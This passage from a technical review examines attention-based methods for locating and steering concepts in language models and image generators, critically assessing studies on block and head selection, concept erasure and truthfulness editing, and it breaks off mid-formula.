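On Llama 3.1 8B, graded labels raise RFM's average from 78.2% to 94.8% and linear regression's from 50.8% to 83.5%. Linear regression with graded labels beats RFM with yes-or-no labels, so on this benchmark better labels help more than a better predictor.

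The 94.8% also appears to be the basis for the headline claim that the full method steers about 95% of concepts. In that experiment, however, the researchers steered every block except the first, so their ranking of blocks did not contribute to the result.

Having more chances to succeed doesn't explain the advantage of graded labels either. The researchers first tried ten steering strengths with graded labels and only six with yes-or-no labels. When they used the same longer list for both, yes-or-no labels averaged 78% and graded labels 95%, much as before.

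That comparison also shows roughly how noisy the scores are. With yes-or-no labels, the score for topophiles fell from 78% to 73% when the list of strengths grew. If the longer list contains the shorter one, as it appears to, trying more strengths can lower the best score only if the answers or the judge's verdicts vary between runs. A difference of five points in a single class is therefore weak evidence that one variant is better.

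Graded labels do not always help. The next table gives average scores for two versions of Llama with 70 billion weights, first with the usual 400 training prompts and then with 1,200.

| Model | Yes-or-no, 400 prompts | Graded, 400 prompts | Yes-or-no, 1,200 prompts | Graded, 1,200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.0% | 72.5% | 83.4% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 83.0% | 72.1% | 85.9% |

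On Llama 3.1 70B with 400 prompts, graded labels score on average more than ten points lower than yes-or-no labels, and do worse in all five classes. With 1,200 prompts, they average about one point higher but remain far behind on personas, at 82.5% against 93.2%. Davarmanesh and colleagues argue that more data makes yes-or-no labels worse because those labels ignore how strongly each prompt activates the concept. The Llama 3.3 results fit this explanation, but on Llama 3.1 the average for yes-or-no labels rose slightly with more data. Attention may be a noisier measure of the concept in some models, so the predictor needs more examples to benefit from it.

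The method also needs a prompt with a separate prefix, because it uses attention to that prefix as the label. Star-rated reviews have no such prefix, so the method can't be used to get a sentiment vector from them.

### Scoring the blocks

The third use of attention is to decide which blocks to steer. Davarmanesh and colleagues use a permutation test to check whether the prefix receives more attention than the same number of randomly chosen positions would. Total attention to the prefix would be the simplest score, but a long prefix would receive a fair amount even if the token spread its attention evenly.

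They run the test separately for each attention head and each prefixed prompt. They add up the weights that the chosen token places on the prefix, then shuffle its weights among the earlier positions and compute the sum again. After 500 shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a sum at least as large as the real one. They use a significance level of 0.01. The shuffle leaves out the weight that the token places on itself and the weight it places on the first token of the prompt, which attracts heavy attention in many heads whatever the prompt is about.

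The block's score, which the researchers call its concept enrichment score, is the share of significant results:

score = significant results / (number of heads × number of prefixed prompts)

Suppose ten positions take part in the shuffle and the prefix occupies three of them. There are 120 ways to choose those three positions. If the prefix holds the three largest weights, only one of the 120 choices does as well, so the exact p-value is about 0.008, which is significant. If it holds the largest, second largest and fourth largest weights, two choices do at least as well, so the p-value is about 0.017, which is not significant.

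Dividing all ten weights in this example by 100 would leave the p-value unchanged, so a head that puts 99% of its attention on the first token can still produce a significant result. The score therefore measures how consistently heads attend more to the prefix than to the other words, rather than how much attention the prefix receives. Davarmanesh and colleagues note that the two quantities do not match perfectly.

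If the weights fell on positions at random, about 1% of the tests would be significant, and a block would score about 0.01. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per block, so 200 prefixed prompts give 6,400 tests per block, of which about 64 would be significant by chance.

A score well above 0.01 is still weak evidence about the concept, because real attention never falls on positions at random. Heads may attend more to instructions than to the statements that follow them, or more to adjacent words than to scattered ones. A prefix asking for British spelling, which involves no fear or persona, might also score higher than the shuffles. The score for such a prefix, matched in length, would be a better baseline than 0.01, but Davarmanesh and colleagues do not report it.

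### Steering the blocks with high scores

To test whether the scores are useful for steering, the researchers sampled 25 concepts, five from each class. For every possible *k*, they steered the *k* blocks with the highest scores, then the *k* blocks with the lowest. On both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, steering the high-scoring blocks worked much better overall.

The scores therefore contain some information about where steering works, but the low-scoring blocks are a weak baseline. In the 8B model, scores are near zero in the first few and last few blocks, so the comparison is largely between the middle of the network and its two ends. Simply steering the middle blocks might work as well. The high-scoring and low-scoring sets also overlap once *k* exceeds half the blocks. If *k* is 20, for example, the sets share at least nine of the 31 blocks that the researchers steered in the 8B model.

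A comparison with randomly chosen blocks is missing. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for other ways of selecting blocks, using difference-in-means vectors on six persona tasks. For an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the average probability given to the answer matching the persona was 77.6% without steering, 85.8% with three random blocks and 86.4% with the best selection method. Random choice therefore gave more than nine tenths of the best method's improvement. Selection mattered more when only one block was steered, with 83.4% for a selected block and 80.0% for a random one.

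On the 3-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, steering three random blocks lowered the probability from 64.3% to 61.6%, while the best selection method raised it to 79.7%. So the choice of blocks can matter a great deal, but a method that beats the worst blocks does not show that the choice matters this much in a particular model.

Steering more blocks generally worked better, which complicates the idea of locating a concept. In the 8B model, Davarmanesh and colleagues got the best results by steering all the blocks. In the 70B model, which has 80 blocks, steering around 70 worked best, though steering about half worked comparably well. If the concept were confined to a few high-scoring blocks, steering the others too should have been useless or harmful. The scores give a sensible order in which to add blocks, but they don't show which blocks lack the concept.

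Part of the explanation may be that activations accumulate across blocks, and a concept vector depends on everything accumulated so far. Suppose the opening marker picks up the fear of marriage from the prefix at block 10 and does not attend to the prefix again. Unless a later block cancels what block 10 added, the fear is still in the marker's activation at block 25, where a predictor can detect it and steering can strengthen it. Block 25 still gets a low score, because the score measures only what the marker draws from the prefix at that block.

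The choice of block also depends on the choice of token. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, ranked blocks by how well the difference in means separates activations with a behaviour from those without it. Their measure, d′, divides the distance between the two groups' averages by the groups' typical spread. For example, if the averages are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4. For five behaviours in three models, they compared the improvement from steering the top-ranked block with that from steering the best of 22 blocks.

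The choice of tokens that gives the best vectors need not be the one that makes the best block easiest to find. With vectors averaged over all the tokens of a response, the top-ranked block recovered a median of 89% of the best improvement, compared with 80% for the last token before the response and 33% for the last token of the response. But when each vector was used in its best block, the last token before the response scored highest, averaging 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.89 for the averaged response and 0.71 for its last token.

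Hsu and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the attention-guided paper, read the last token at every block and steer after each one, without selecting particular tokens or blocks. When they let the steering strength vary with the input, they could steer on several tasks by changing a single neuron per block. A block's response to steering is therefore poor evidence that the block contained the concept before steering.

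### How the scores differ between models

Davarmanesh and colleagues mapped every block's scores for all 512 concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores are generally highest from block 5 to block 20. Fears, topophiles and moods have similar profiles, while experts and personas vary more from concept to concept.

The pattern of scores is different in the larger models. High scores tend to lie towards the front of the network in Llama 3.3 70B and towards the back in Qwen2.5 14B and 32B. For topophiles and personas, the 70B Llama has two bands of high scores, at blocks 10 to 40 and 65 to 75. Together they cover 42 of the 80 blocks, although the researchers describe the effective blocks in these larger models as a small subset.

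The maps could mean that Llama stores information about Copenhagen early and Qwen stores it late, but they are equally consistent with closing tokens that attend to the prefix at different depths, perhaps because the models differ in training or chat format. The test of high-scoring against low-scoring blocks covered only the two Llama models, so it doesn't show whether Qwen's late blocks are the best ones to steer.

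### Storage or route

An experiment that changes attention directly supports the view that attention to a prefix is a route by which the prefix affects the answer. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, add a constant B to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens, in every head and block, before the model turns the scores into weights. This multiplies the instruction's share of attention, relative to everything else, by e^B. If a token gives the instruction 0.10 of its attention and B is 2, the new share is

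0.10 × 7.39 / (0.10 × 7.39 + 0.90) ≈ 0.45

On 15 tasks, including expressing emotions and adopting a persona, this method matched or outperformed plain prompting and several steering methods. The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

Guardieiro and colleagues explain the effect with an idealised model in which *m* rules from the instruction compete with *k* rules from the rest of the prompt. The push needed to override the instruction grows by a factor of (*m*e^B + *k*) / (*m* + *k*), which is about 2.3 for one instruction rule, four competing rules and B = 2. If B is too large, the language model neglects the user's question because all the other text receives less attention.

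These results make the assumption behind the graded labels more plausible, because more attention to an instruction tends to strengthen its effect. But the boost works only while the instruction is in the prompt, and it provides no evidence about which weights hold the model's knowledge of the persona named in the instruction.

Attention to the prefix is an incomplete measure even of the route by which the concept reaches the chosen token, because it counts only direct attention from that token. Attention might move the concept from the prefix to the opening marker in one block, and from the marker to the newline in the next. The newline would then carry the concept without having attended to the prefix. The measure also leaves out the value vectors.

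Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, try to separate the parts of a model that hold an ability from those that only collect or pass on its signals. They start with a base model and a version of it with further training that follows instructions better. They find a direction in the trained version's activations that represents following an instruction, then copy the weights of one head or neuron at a time into the base model. The score is the share of the gap between the two models that the copied weights close:

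(similarity after copying − similarity in the base model) / (similarity in the trained model − similarity in the base model)

Here similarity means how closely the activation at a chosen block and token aligns with the direction. If it is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the trained model and 0.3 after copying one head's trained weights into the base model, the copy closes a fifth of the gap.

Sun and colleagues find that the signals for instruction following likely originate in early blocks. Attention heads in the middle blocks then gather these signals and route them into the common direction, and later parts of the network turn the result into a response. If fears and personas work in a similar way, the middle blocks of Llama 3.1 8B may score highest because their heads collect what earlier blocks supply. Editing the weights of those middle blocks could still change the behaviour, but it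 would alter how the signals are routed and leave their sources intact.

Weight patching can also miss relevant weights. For attention heads, Sun and colleagues copy only the query and output weights, because several heads may share the key and value weights. They therefore don't examine changes that training made to the value weights, which determine what a head passes on. The method also finds only differences between the two models. If the base model already encoded what it is like to dread marriage, and further training left that unchanged, copying weights from one model to the other would not reveal where it is encoded.

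## Tracing a concept by attention in image generators

In an image generator, the words of the prompt and the picture they describe start out as separate sets of vectors. This makes it easier to trace a concept from one to the other than it is in a language model. Researchers trace the concept by measuring attention from parts of the picture to the words that name it. Attention to a prefix uses the same idea but leaves out the value vectors, which the main methods for images include.

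### How words reach the picture

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps until an image remains. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into one vector per token, and these vectors guide every step. Older models such as Stable Diffusion remove the noise with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it. Newer ones use a diffusion transformer, whose tokens are patches of the image.

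The prompt influences the picture mainly through cross-attention. Each image position has a query vector *q*, and each prompt token has a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. One head's attention weight from position *p* to prompt token *j* is

attn(*p*, *j*) = softmaxⱼ(*q*ₚ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

where *d* is the number of entries in *q* and *k*, and the softmax makes the weights over all prompt tokens add up to 1. As in a language model, the head then passes on the weighted sum of the value vectors. *Localized Text-to-Image Generation for Free via Cross Attention Control* (2023) interprets each weight as how much a head attends to a given word while generating a given part of the image. Laid out over the image, the weights for the word "dog" form a map.

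In a U-Net, cross-attention carries information only from the text to the image. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) contrasts this with newer models such as FLUX, which put prompt tokens and image patches in one sequence where they all attend to one another. In these models, the text vectors change from block to block and take in information about the image.

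Many diffusion transformers also feed their blocks a single vector that summarizes the whole prompt. Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers* that this vector contributes little in its usual role. Attention is therefore a sensible place to look for how the prompt's words affect the image.

### Where in the picture, and where in the network

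An attention map for "dog" shows where the dog is in the picture, but not which blocks put it there. A block could yield a perfect outline of the dog without affecting whether the image contains one.

*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent method for drawing such maps. It adds tokens to FLUX for concepts such as "cat" or "sky", which the prompt doesn't need to mention. These tokens attend to the image patches and to one another, but the patches don't attend to them, so the image stays the same. At each block, the dot product of a concept token's attention output with a patch's attention output measures how well the two match, and a softmax normalizes each patch's scores across the concepts.

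To test the maps, Helbling and colleagues added noise to 4,276 real photographs, ran them through FLUX, and compared the maps with outlines of the main object. The score was the area shared by the two shapes divided by the area they cover together, averaged over the classes. ConceptAttention scored 71.0%, compared with 59.9% for FLUX's ordinary cross-attention maps. On photographs with several kinds of object, the scores were 51.4% and 27.0%. These results show that the concepts can be read from the patches, but the experiments did not change the network, so they provide little evidence about which blocks matter for generation.

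The maps were sharper in the later of the 18 blocks that Helbling and colleagues used. *TexTailor* (2026) reports an experiment that cut off the text from one block at a time in FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen Image. The images suffered most when the block was one of roughly the first 20. In FLUX, those probably include all 18 blocks used for the maps, but neither experiment shows whether the blocks with the sharpest maps are the ones that depend most on the text. Removing a single block entirely usually had little effect, so a test that acts on one block at a time can easily miss a concept that several blocks handle together.

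### Causal tracing and prompt swaps in U-Nets

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing from language models to Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They added noise to the vector for a word such as "Van Gogh". Then, for one layer at a time, they restored the activations from a clean run at every denoising step. They checked whether the concept had returned using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text.

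Restoring many of the U-Net's layers could bring a concept back, and which ones did depended on the kind of concept. Restoring the first self-attention layer, in which image positions attend to one another, brought back a style but not an object, colour or action. Cross-attention layers mostly had no such effect. In the text encoder, only restoring the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject's name brought a concept back. In this case the traced location did predict where an edit would work, since a formula that rewrote one weight matrix there removed styles and objects in under a second, while the same edit at the encoder's other layers failed.

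The result did not carry over to newer models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found no single such place in the text encoders of SD-XL and DeepFloyd. They instead gave a few adjacent cross-attention layers a different prompt, such as one asking for "a painting" rather than a Van Gogh, and kept the original prompt in all other layers. They tried every group of adjacent layers to find the smallest that removed the concept. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers controlled style. In SD-XL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers controlled style and five others controlled objects. Five people compared images made with and without the prompt swap, and 92.58% of their judgements confirmed that the concept had changed.

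The findings that cross-attention layers hardly mattered in 2023 and controlled style in 2024 can both hold because they came from different tests. Restoring a layer tests whether that layer alone can bring the concept back, while swapping the prompt tests whether the concept survives without the chosen layers. If a style appears only when layers 8 and 9 both receive the artist's name, restoring either one brings nothing back, but withholding the name from both removes the style.

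In DeepFloyd, even the swap did not find the same location for concepts of the same kind. Layers starting at 6 controlled the picture of the British monarch, and layers starting at 12 controlled that of the US president. Editing the weights in these layers also worked poorly. Basu and colleagues attribute the poor edits to DeepFloyd's text encoder, which spreads information about a subject over later tokens, whereas their formula changes only what the layer does with the subject's last token.

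### Attention contribution

A prompt swap requires generating new images for every group of layers. Attention contribution instead gives a score for every layer from ordinary runs of the model. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, define it for an image position *p* and the set *C* of prompt tokens that name the concept:

score(*p*) = ‖ [ Σ attn¹(*p*, *j*) *v*¹ⱼ ; … ; Σ attnᴴ(*p*, *j*) *v*ᴴⱼ ] ‖

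Each sum runs over the tokens *j* in *C*, and the superscripts number the heads from 1 to H. Each head adds up the concept tokens' value vectors, weighted by attention. Joining the results from all heads end to end gives a single vector, and the score is its magnitude.

Suppose there are two heads and the concept is a single token. The first head gives the token a weight of 0.8, but its value vector is (0.1, 0), so it passes on (0.08, 0). The second head gives the token a weight of 0.2, but its value vector is (3, 4), so it passes on (0.6, 0.8). The long vector is (0.08, 0, 0.6, 0.8), and its length is about 1.00. The second head supplies nearly all of the score, although it attends to the concept a quarter as much as the first.

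Raw attention weight can also mislead because some tokens, known as attention sinks, attract a great deal of attention whatever they mean. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) found the most-attended token for each head and denoising step in Stable Diffusion 3 and removed all attention to it at block 12, where the top token received about 9.5% of all attention on average. Over 553 prompts, the match between image and prompt changed by −0.0005 on the CLIP scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. The images did change, about six times as much as when attention to the same number of random tokens was removed. Heavy attention to a token therefore indicated some influence on the image, but was a poor guide to whether the image would match the prompt.

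Attention contribution also has weaknesses. The version in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) passes each head's result through the layer's output matrix, adds the results together, and takes the length of the sum. If one head adds (2, 0) to a patch and another adds (−2, 0), this version gives 0, which is what the patch receives. The version that places the heads end to end gives √8, or about 2.8, if the output matrix leaves lengths unchanged.

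Neither version measures what the signal contains. If the word "Batman" mostly conveyed that a person belongs at this spot, the score would be just as high as if it conveyed the cape and mask. Both groups average the score over many prompts that name the concept, but they don't subtract the score a neutral phrase such as "a person" would get in place of the concept's name.

### Ranking the blocks of a diffusion transformer

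Zarei and colleagues used attention contribution to rank the blocks of the diffusion transformers PixArt-α (28 blocks), FLUX (57) and SANA (10). For each concept, they ran about 10 to 20 prompts, such as "the Batman walking through a desert", and averaged the contribution of the concept's tokens over all patches, prompts and random seeds.

They tested the ranking by giving the top blocks a neutral prompt ("a character walking through a desert") while the other blocks kept the original. In PixArt-α, changing the prompt in four blocks was enough to remove the style of about 80% of the artists. Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's around 12. In FLUX, changing it in two blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, but animals were harder to remove.

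The researchers conclude that some knowledge is concentrated in a few blocks and some is spread out. But the swap measures how many blocks must lose the word before the picture changes, which shows how information is routed rather than where it is stored. In FLUX the swap also replaces more than the word, because Zarei and colleagues take the replacement text vectors from a separate run with the neutral prompt, and those vectors have already picked up information about that run's image.

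To check the ranking against an exhaustive search, they tried all 28 groups of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-α. The best group lowered the CLIP score for an artist's style by 0.0232, and the six top-ranked blocks lowered it by 0.0194. On a measure designed for style, the drops were 0.0812 and 0.0700. The ranking achieved about 85% of the best group's effect with roughly a twenty-eighth of the computation. It fell short even though its six blocks, unlike those in the search, did not have to be consecutive, so attention contribution is a good but imperfect guide to where the swap works best. The comparison would be more informative with the result for an average group, because six blocks are more than a fifth of the model and a random six might also remove a good part of the style.

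Zarei and colleagues then fine-tuned only the top blocks of PixArt-α. To erase the styles of 30 artists, one at a time, they trained five of the 28 blocks to respond to the artist's name as they would to "a painting". This worked about as well as training the whole model, took 15–20% less time, used about 30% less memory, and did less harm to other styles. To teach the model a new subject from a few photographs, they trained nine blocks, which worked better than full fine-tuning.

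The paper does not report the same training on randomly chosen blocks. Training any five blocks would save about as much memory and leave most of the model unchanged, so these benefits are not evidence that the ranking found the right five. Only the strength of the erasure could be evidence of that, but without random blocks for comparison, it isn't clear how much the ranking contributed.

### Scoring layer, scale and position together

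Jiang and colleagues extend the approach to generators that build an image from coarse to fine. Their main example, Infinity-8B, starts with a tiny grid covering the whole picture and predicts a finer grid at each following scale, using ten scales for a 512 × 512 pixel image. Every scale passes through all the layers. Their method, LoCo, computes the attention contribution for each combination of layer, scale and position, averages it over prompts, and selects the top 5% of combinations.

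LoCo offers two ways to erase a concept. The training-free version gives the selected combinations a neutral prompt while the image is generated. The other version trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, so that the model's predictions for a prompt containing the concept match the original model's predictions for the neutral prompt. An error at a coarse scale would spread to every finer one, so during training the model receives the coarser scales of the neutral image. Another term in the training objective keeps the model's predictions for ten unrelated concepts unchanged.

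A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it's not obvious how fine-tuning can be confined to some positions. Jiang and colleagues give the formula for their experiments on teaching a model new subjects:

new output = old output + *M* × adapter output

where *M* is 1 at the selected combinations and 0 elsewhere. The edit therefore consists of new weights together with a list of where to apply them. Without the list, the adapter would act on the entire picture at every scale.

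The table shows their results for erasing nudity from Infinity-8B. An automatic classifier made the detections in images generated from 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate content. FID measures how far images generated from 10,000 ordinary captions are from real photographs, and lower is better.

| Edit | Nudity detections | FID | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 211 | 29.32 | – |
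| Full fine-tuning | 82 | 30.14 | 35 min |
| Selected scales only | 159 | 48.24 | 12 min |
| Selected layers only | 96 | 33.21 | 10 min |
| Layers and scales | 87 | 31.87 | 8 min |
| LoCo, top 1% | 118 | 29.42 | 3 min |
| LoCo, top 5% | 75 | 29.90 | 6 min |
| LoCo, top 10% | 59 | 32.14 | 10 min |
| LoCo, training-free | 55 | 52.42 | – |

With the top 5%, fine-tuning removes almost two thirds of the detections and barely affects FID. The training-free version removes slightly more but seriously damages ordinary images. Few ordinary captions relate to nudity, so the selected combinations evidently also carry a lot of other content.

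The advantage over full fine-tuning is small, at 75 detections against 82, and Jiang and colleagues report no error bars. Full fine-tuning also leaves more detections for violence (384 against 306) and for nudity in a second model, HunyuanImage-3.0 (151 against 112). However, all the figures for full fine-tuning of Infinity-8B are identical to those for S-VARE, an earlier erasure method, so the comparison probably changes the training objective as well as the location. If the objective were the same, full fine-tuning should have reached 59 detections or fewer, not 82, because detections fall steadily to 59 as the share of combinations edited rises from 1% to 10%.

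Selecting by layer alone leaves 96 detections and gives a worse FID, which is better evidence that scale and position matter. But the budgets may differ here too, since the layer-only edit took longer to train.

### Random positions as a control

An appendix to the LoCo paper includes the random-site control that Zarei and colleagues' work lacks. It compares the top 5% of combinations with the bottom 5% and a random 5%, using 500 prompts for various concepts. CLIP scores measure how much of the concept remains and how well the rest of the picture matches the prompt.

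| Combinations edited in Infinity | Concept remaining | Rest of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Bottom 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Top 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

The random edit reduces the concept about a third as much as the top edit does. It also harms the rest of the picture, so some of that reduction probably comes from general damage. The comparison is fairly good evidence that LoCo's scores identify better places to edit than chance does. The evidence would be stronger if it used nudity counts instead of CLIP scores and included the spread over several random draws.

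The random combinations may also differ from the selected ones in scale. Fine scales have far more positions than coarse ones, so a random draw consists almost entirely of fine-scale positions. If the top 5% includes more coarse positions, the control may mainly show that coarse scales matter more. A fairer control would draw as many random positions from each layer and scale as LoCo selects there.

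### The first two scales

Jiang and colleagues report that 94.7% of the concept signal LoCo targets lies in the first two scales, before the picture has any detailed layout. They cite this against the concern that LoCo merely learns where in a picture a concept tends to appear. On this view, the early scales determine that the image will contain a naked person, and the later scales only refine the image.

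Jiang and colleagues do not say how they computed the percentage, and it can't be a simple sum over the selected positions unless the scores are extremely uneven. Infinity's first scale has a single position. If the second is a 2 × 2 grid and the last is 32 × 32, the first two scales hold five positions and the last holds 1,024. Even if LoCo selected all five in every layer, they would make up at most about a tenth of the top 5%. To account for 94.7% of the total, their scores would have to average more than 150 times those of the other selected positions. The figure may instead come from averaging over positions within each scale, as Jiang and colleagues do for their heatmaps, which would give the one position in the first scale as much weight as all the positions in the last combined.

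The claim also fits poorly with the result for selecting scales alone, which left 159 detections, more than any other edit in the table. If nearly all of the signal were in two scales, choosing the right scales should have left far fewer.

*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that the first scale is unusual. In a smaller version of Infinity with 2 billion weights, the single position of the first scale was the most-attended token in 37.5% of heads and among the top five in all of them. In the two diffusion models tested, the first token was the most attended in less than 1% of heads.

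Later positions could therefore get an early concept from the first one, and LoCo's score would miss this indirect route, just as attention to a prefix does. But Li and colleagues warn that the image isn't necessarily sensitive to the places where attention gathers, so heavy attention to the first position doesn't show that the concept enters there.

At the finer scales, the positions LoCo selects partly reflect the layout of the picture. Jiang and colleagues note that the combined heatmap for nudity often outlines a human figure. They also report that the combinations selected for different concepts hardly overlap. The shared combinations make up only 4.4% of all those selected for either concept, not far above the 2.6% expected for two random selections of 5%. But the concepts tested were Van Gogh's style, Batman, nudity and the Eiffel Tower, which would usually occupy different parts of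 an image, so the low overlap may partly reflect where they appear. Two characters who both stand in the middle of the picture would be a harder test of whether each concept has its own route through the network.

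## Selecting attention heads, and whether the selection matters

A block's attention output is the sum of one vector from each head. In a model with 32 blocks of 32 heads, researchers can therefore rank 1,024 heads instead of 32 blocks. They can also edit a head just by multiplying its vector by a number before the model adds it to the sum.

### Scoring heads by their alignment with a concept vector

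Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, introduce one method for choosing heads and another for editing them. Scalable Attention Module Discovery (SAMD) does the choosing. It needs a concept vector *v* and a set *D* of inputs that contain the concept. If *a*ₕ(*p*) is the vector that head *h* adds to the activation of a fixed token for input *p*, the head's score is

score(*h*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ cos(*a*ₕ(*p*), *v*)

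where the sum runs over the inputs in *D*. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. SAMD keeps the K heads with the highest scores.

Scalar Attention Module Intervention (SAMI) multiplies the output of every selected head by the same number *s*:

activation after the block = activation before it + Σ *a*ₕ (other heads) + *s* Σ *a*ₕ (selected heads) + MLP output

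An *s* above 1 amplifies the heads, 0 removes them, and −1 reverses them. Multiplying the heads' output weights by *s* has the same effect, so one can apply SAMI during a run or build it into the model permanently.

The cosine ignores length. Suppose *v* is (1, 0), one head adds (0.1, 0) and another adds (3, 4). The first head has a cosine of 1 and the second only 0.6, so SAMD ranks the first higher, although the second adds thirty times as much along *v*. Attention contribution measures the size of a signal but ignores its direction.

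For most of their language experiments, Su and colleagues used a 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 model with 208 heads. They took the concept vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They kept five heads per concept because a plot of the sorted scores showed a gap after the fifth. For the concept "French", all five were in the later blocks. Reversing them lowered the share of 3,188 French questions that the model answered in French from 85.35% to 1.66%. Steering with the autoencoder's vector lowered the share to 3.98% at best, even after a search for the best strength.

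The other language examples are anecdotal. With its "dog" heads reversed, the model named the hummingbird as the best-known animal that barks. With its "San Francisco" heads reversed, it listed New York City, London and Chicago among five California cities, so the edit evidently damaged more than the name San Francisco. Su and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder's direction mixes several concepts.

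Su and colleagues also amplified five heads for step-by-step reasoning, using a vector computed from 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 84.61% to 85.44% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 54.36% to 56.71% in a 7-billion-weight Gemma model. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the gains are about 11 and 31 correct answers. They chose *s* by trying several values, and if they did so on these test problems, a gain of 11 could easily be luck.

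The clearest results come from a vision transformer that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Each class's concept vector is the row of the final weight matrix used to compute that class's score, and SAMD selects three heads per class. As *s* falls from 1 to −1, accuracy on the target class falls to 0% on average, while overall accuracy drops only slightly.

This result almost follows from how SAMD selects the heads. Apart from a normalization step, a class's score is the dot product of *v* with everything the blocks have added. Suppose "tabby cat" scores 10, with 4 of that from the three selected heads, and the next class scores 6. Reversing the heads' contribution lowers the cat's score to 10 − 2 × 4 = 2, so the model picks the other class. The selected heads are mostly in the last blocks, where they produce the answer. Earlier blocks may have already recognised the cat.

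### Head relevance vectors in image generators

*Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2024) scores all 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 34 visual concepts, such as colour, material and animals, each represented by ten words. At every denoising step, the researchers draw one word per concept and compute how strongly the image positions would attend to it in each head, whether or not the word is in the prompt. They average this attention over the image, and the concept with the highest average gains one point at that head.

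With 2,100 images and 50 steps per image, each head gets 105,000 points spread over the 34 concepts. A concept's head relevance vector lists its points at all 128 heads, rescaled to average 1. Counting points keeps a few heads from dominating, because raw attention scores are up to eight times as large in some heads as in others, and the softmax turns large scores into nearly all-or-nothing weights. But the points, like attention to a prefix, don't account for the value vectors.

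To test the vectors, Park and colleagues changed heads one after another by multiplying their attention to the prompt's words by −2, which reverses and doubles the signal. In an image of a copper object, the copper disappeared once they had changed the 11 most relevant heads. When they started from the least relevant heads, it remained visible until they had changed 71.

The lowest-ranked heads are a weak baseline, as with blocks, and an appendix adds random orders for comparison. For each order, Park and colleagues weaken the heads once from first to last and once from last to first, measuring how well the image matches the concept's words as they go. The area between the two curves is large if the heads that matter come early in the order. For a random order it should be near zero, because general damage affects both curves alike.

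| Concept | Order by relevance | Best of three random orders | Mean of three random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric patterns | 14.75 | 4.29 | 0.27 |
| Furniture | 14.42 | 8.38 | 1.96 |
| Image style | 9.46 | 2.20 | −0.50 |
| Animals | 8.13 | 3.02 | 0.10 |
| Colour | 7.33 | 5.33 | 0.04 |
| Material | 6.63 | 5.85 | 1.86 |

The relevance order beats all three random orders for each of the six concepts. An order with no information about the heads would do this for one concept a quarter of the time, and for six independent concepts about once in 4,000 tries. The vectors therefore contain information about which heads matter. For material, the concept in the copper example, one random order did almost as well. The random orders also mix heads from all layers, so part of the advantage may come from ranking whole layers correctly.

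The vectors can also help Stable Diffusion interpret ambiguous words. It often generates an image of the plant when a prompt uses "lavender" as a colour. To correct this, Park and colleagues multiply each head's attention to that word by twice the head's colour score minus its plant score. Human raters judged 15.9% of the images from ten ambiguous prompts to be misreadings, down from 63.0%.

### The best possible edit at randomly chosen heads

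In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) built an example in which the evidence from editing looked as strong as it could be, then showed that it gave no support for localization. They started from inference-time intervention (ITI), a method for making a model's answers more truthful. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

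ITI trains a probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones and keeps the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then adds a vector at each of these heads, based on the difference in means between true and false answers. Wang and Veitch multiplied the average truthfulness of the resulting answers by their average informativeness, because a model can avoid false answers by declining every question.

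They first repeated the edit on 16 random sets of 16 heads, computing new vectors for each set. Editing the heads chosen by probes worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect. This seems to show that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

ITI uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors. If a probe cannot separate true from false answers at some head, the vector computed there, a difference in means, is probably mostly noise. The edit may then fail because the vector is bad, even if a better vector at the same head would have worked.

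So Wang and Veitch trained the edit instead. For a question with a truthful answer *y*⁺ and an untruthful answer *y*⁻, training minimises

( log[π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)] − log[π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻)] − 1/(2τ) )²

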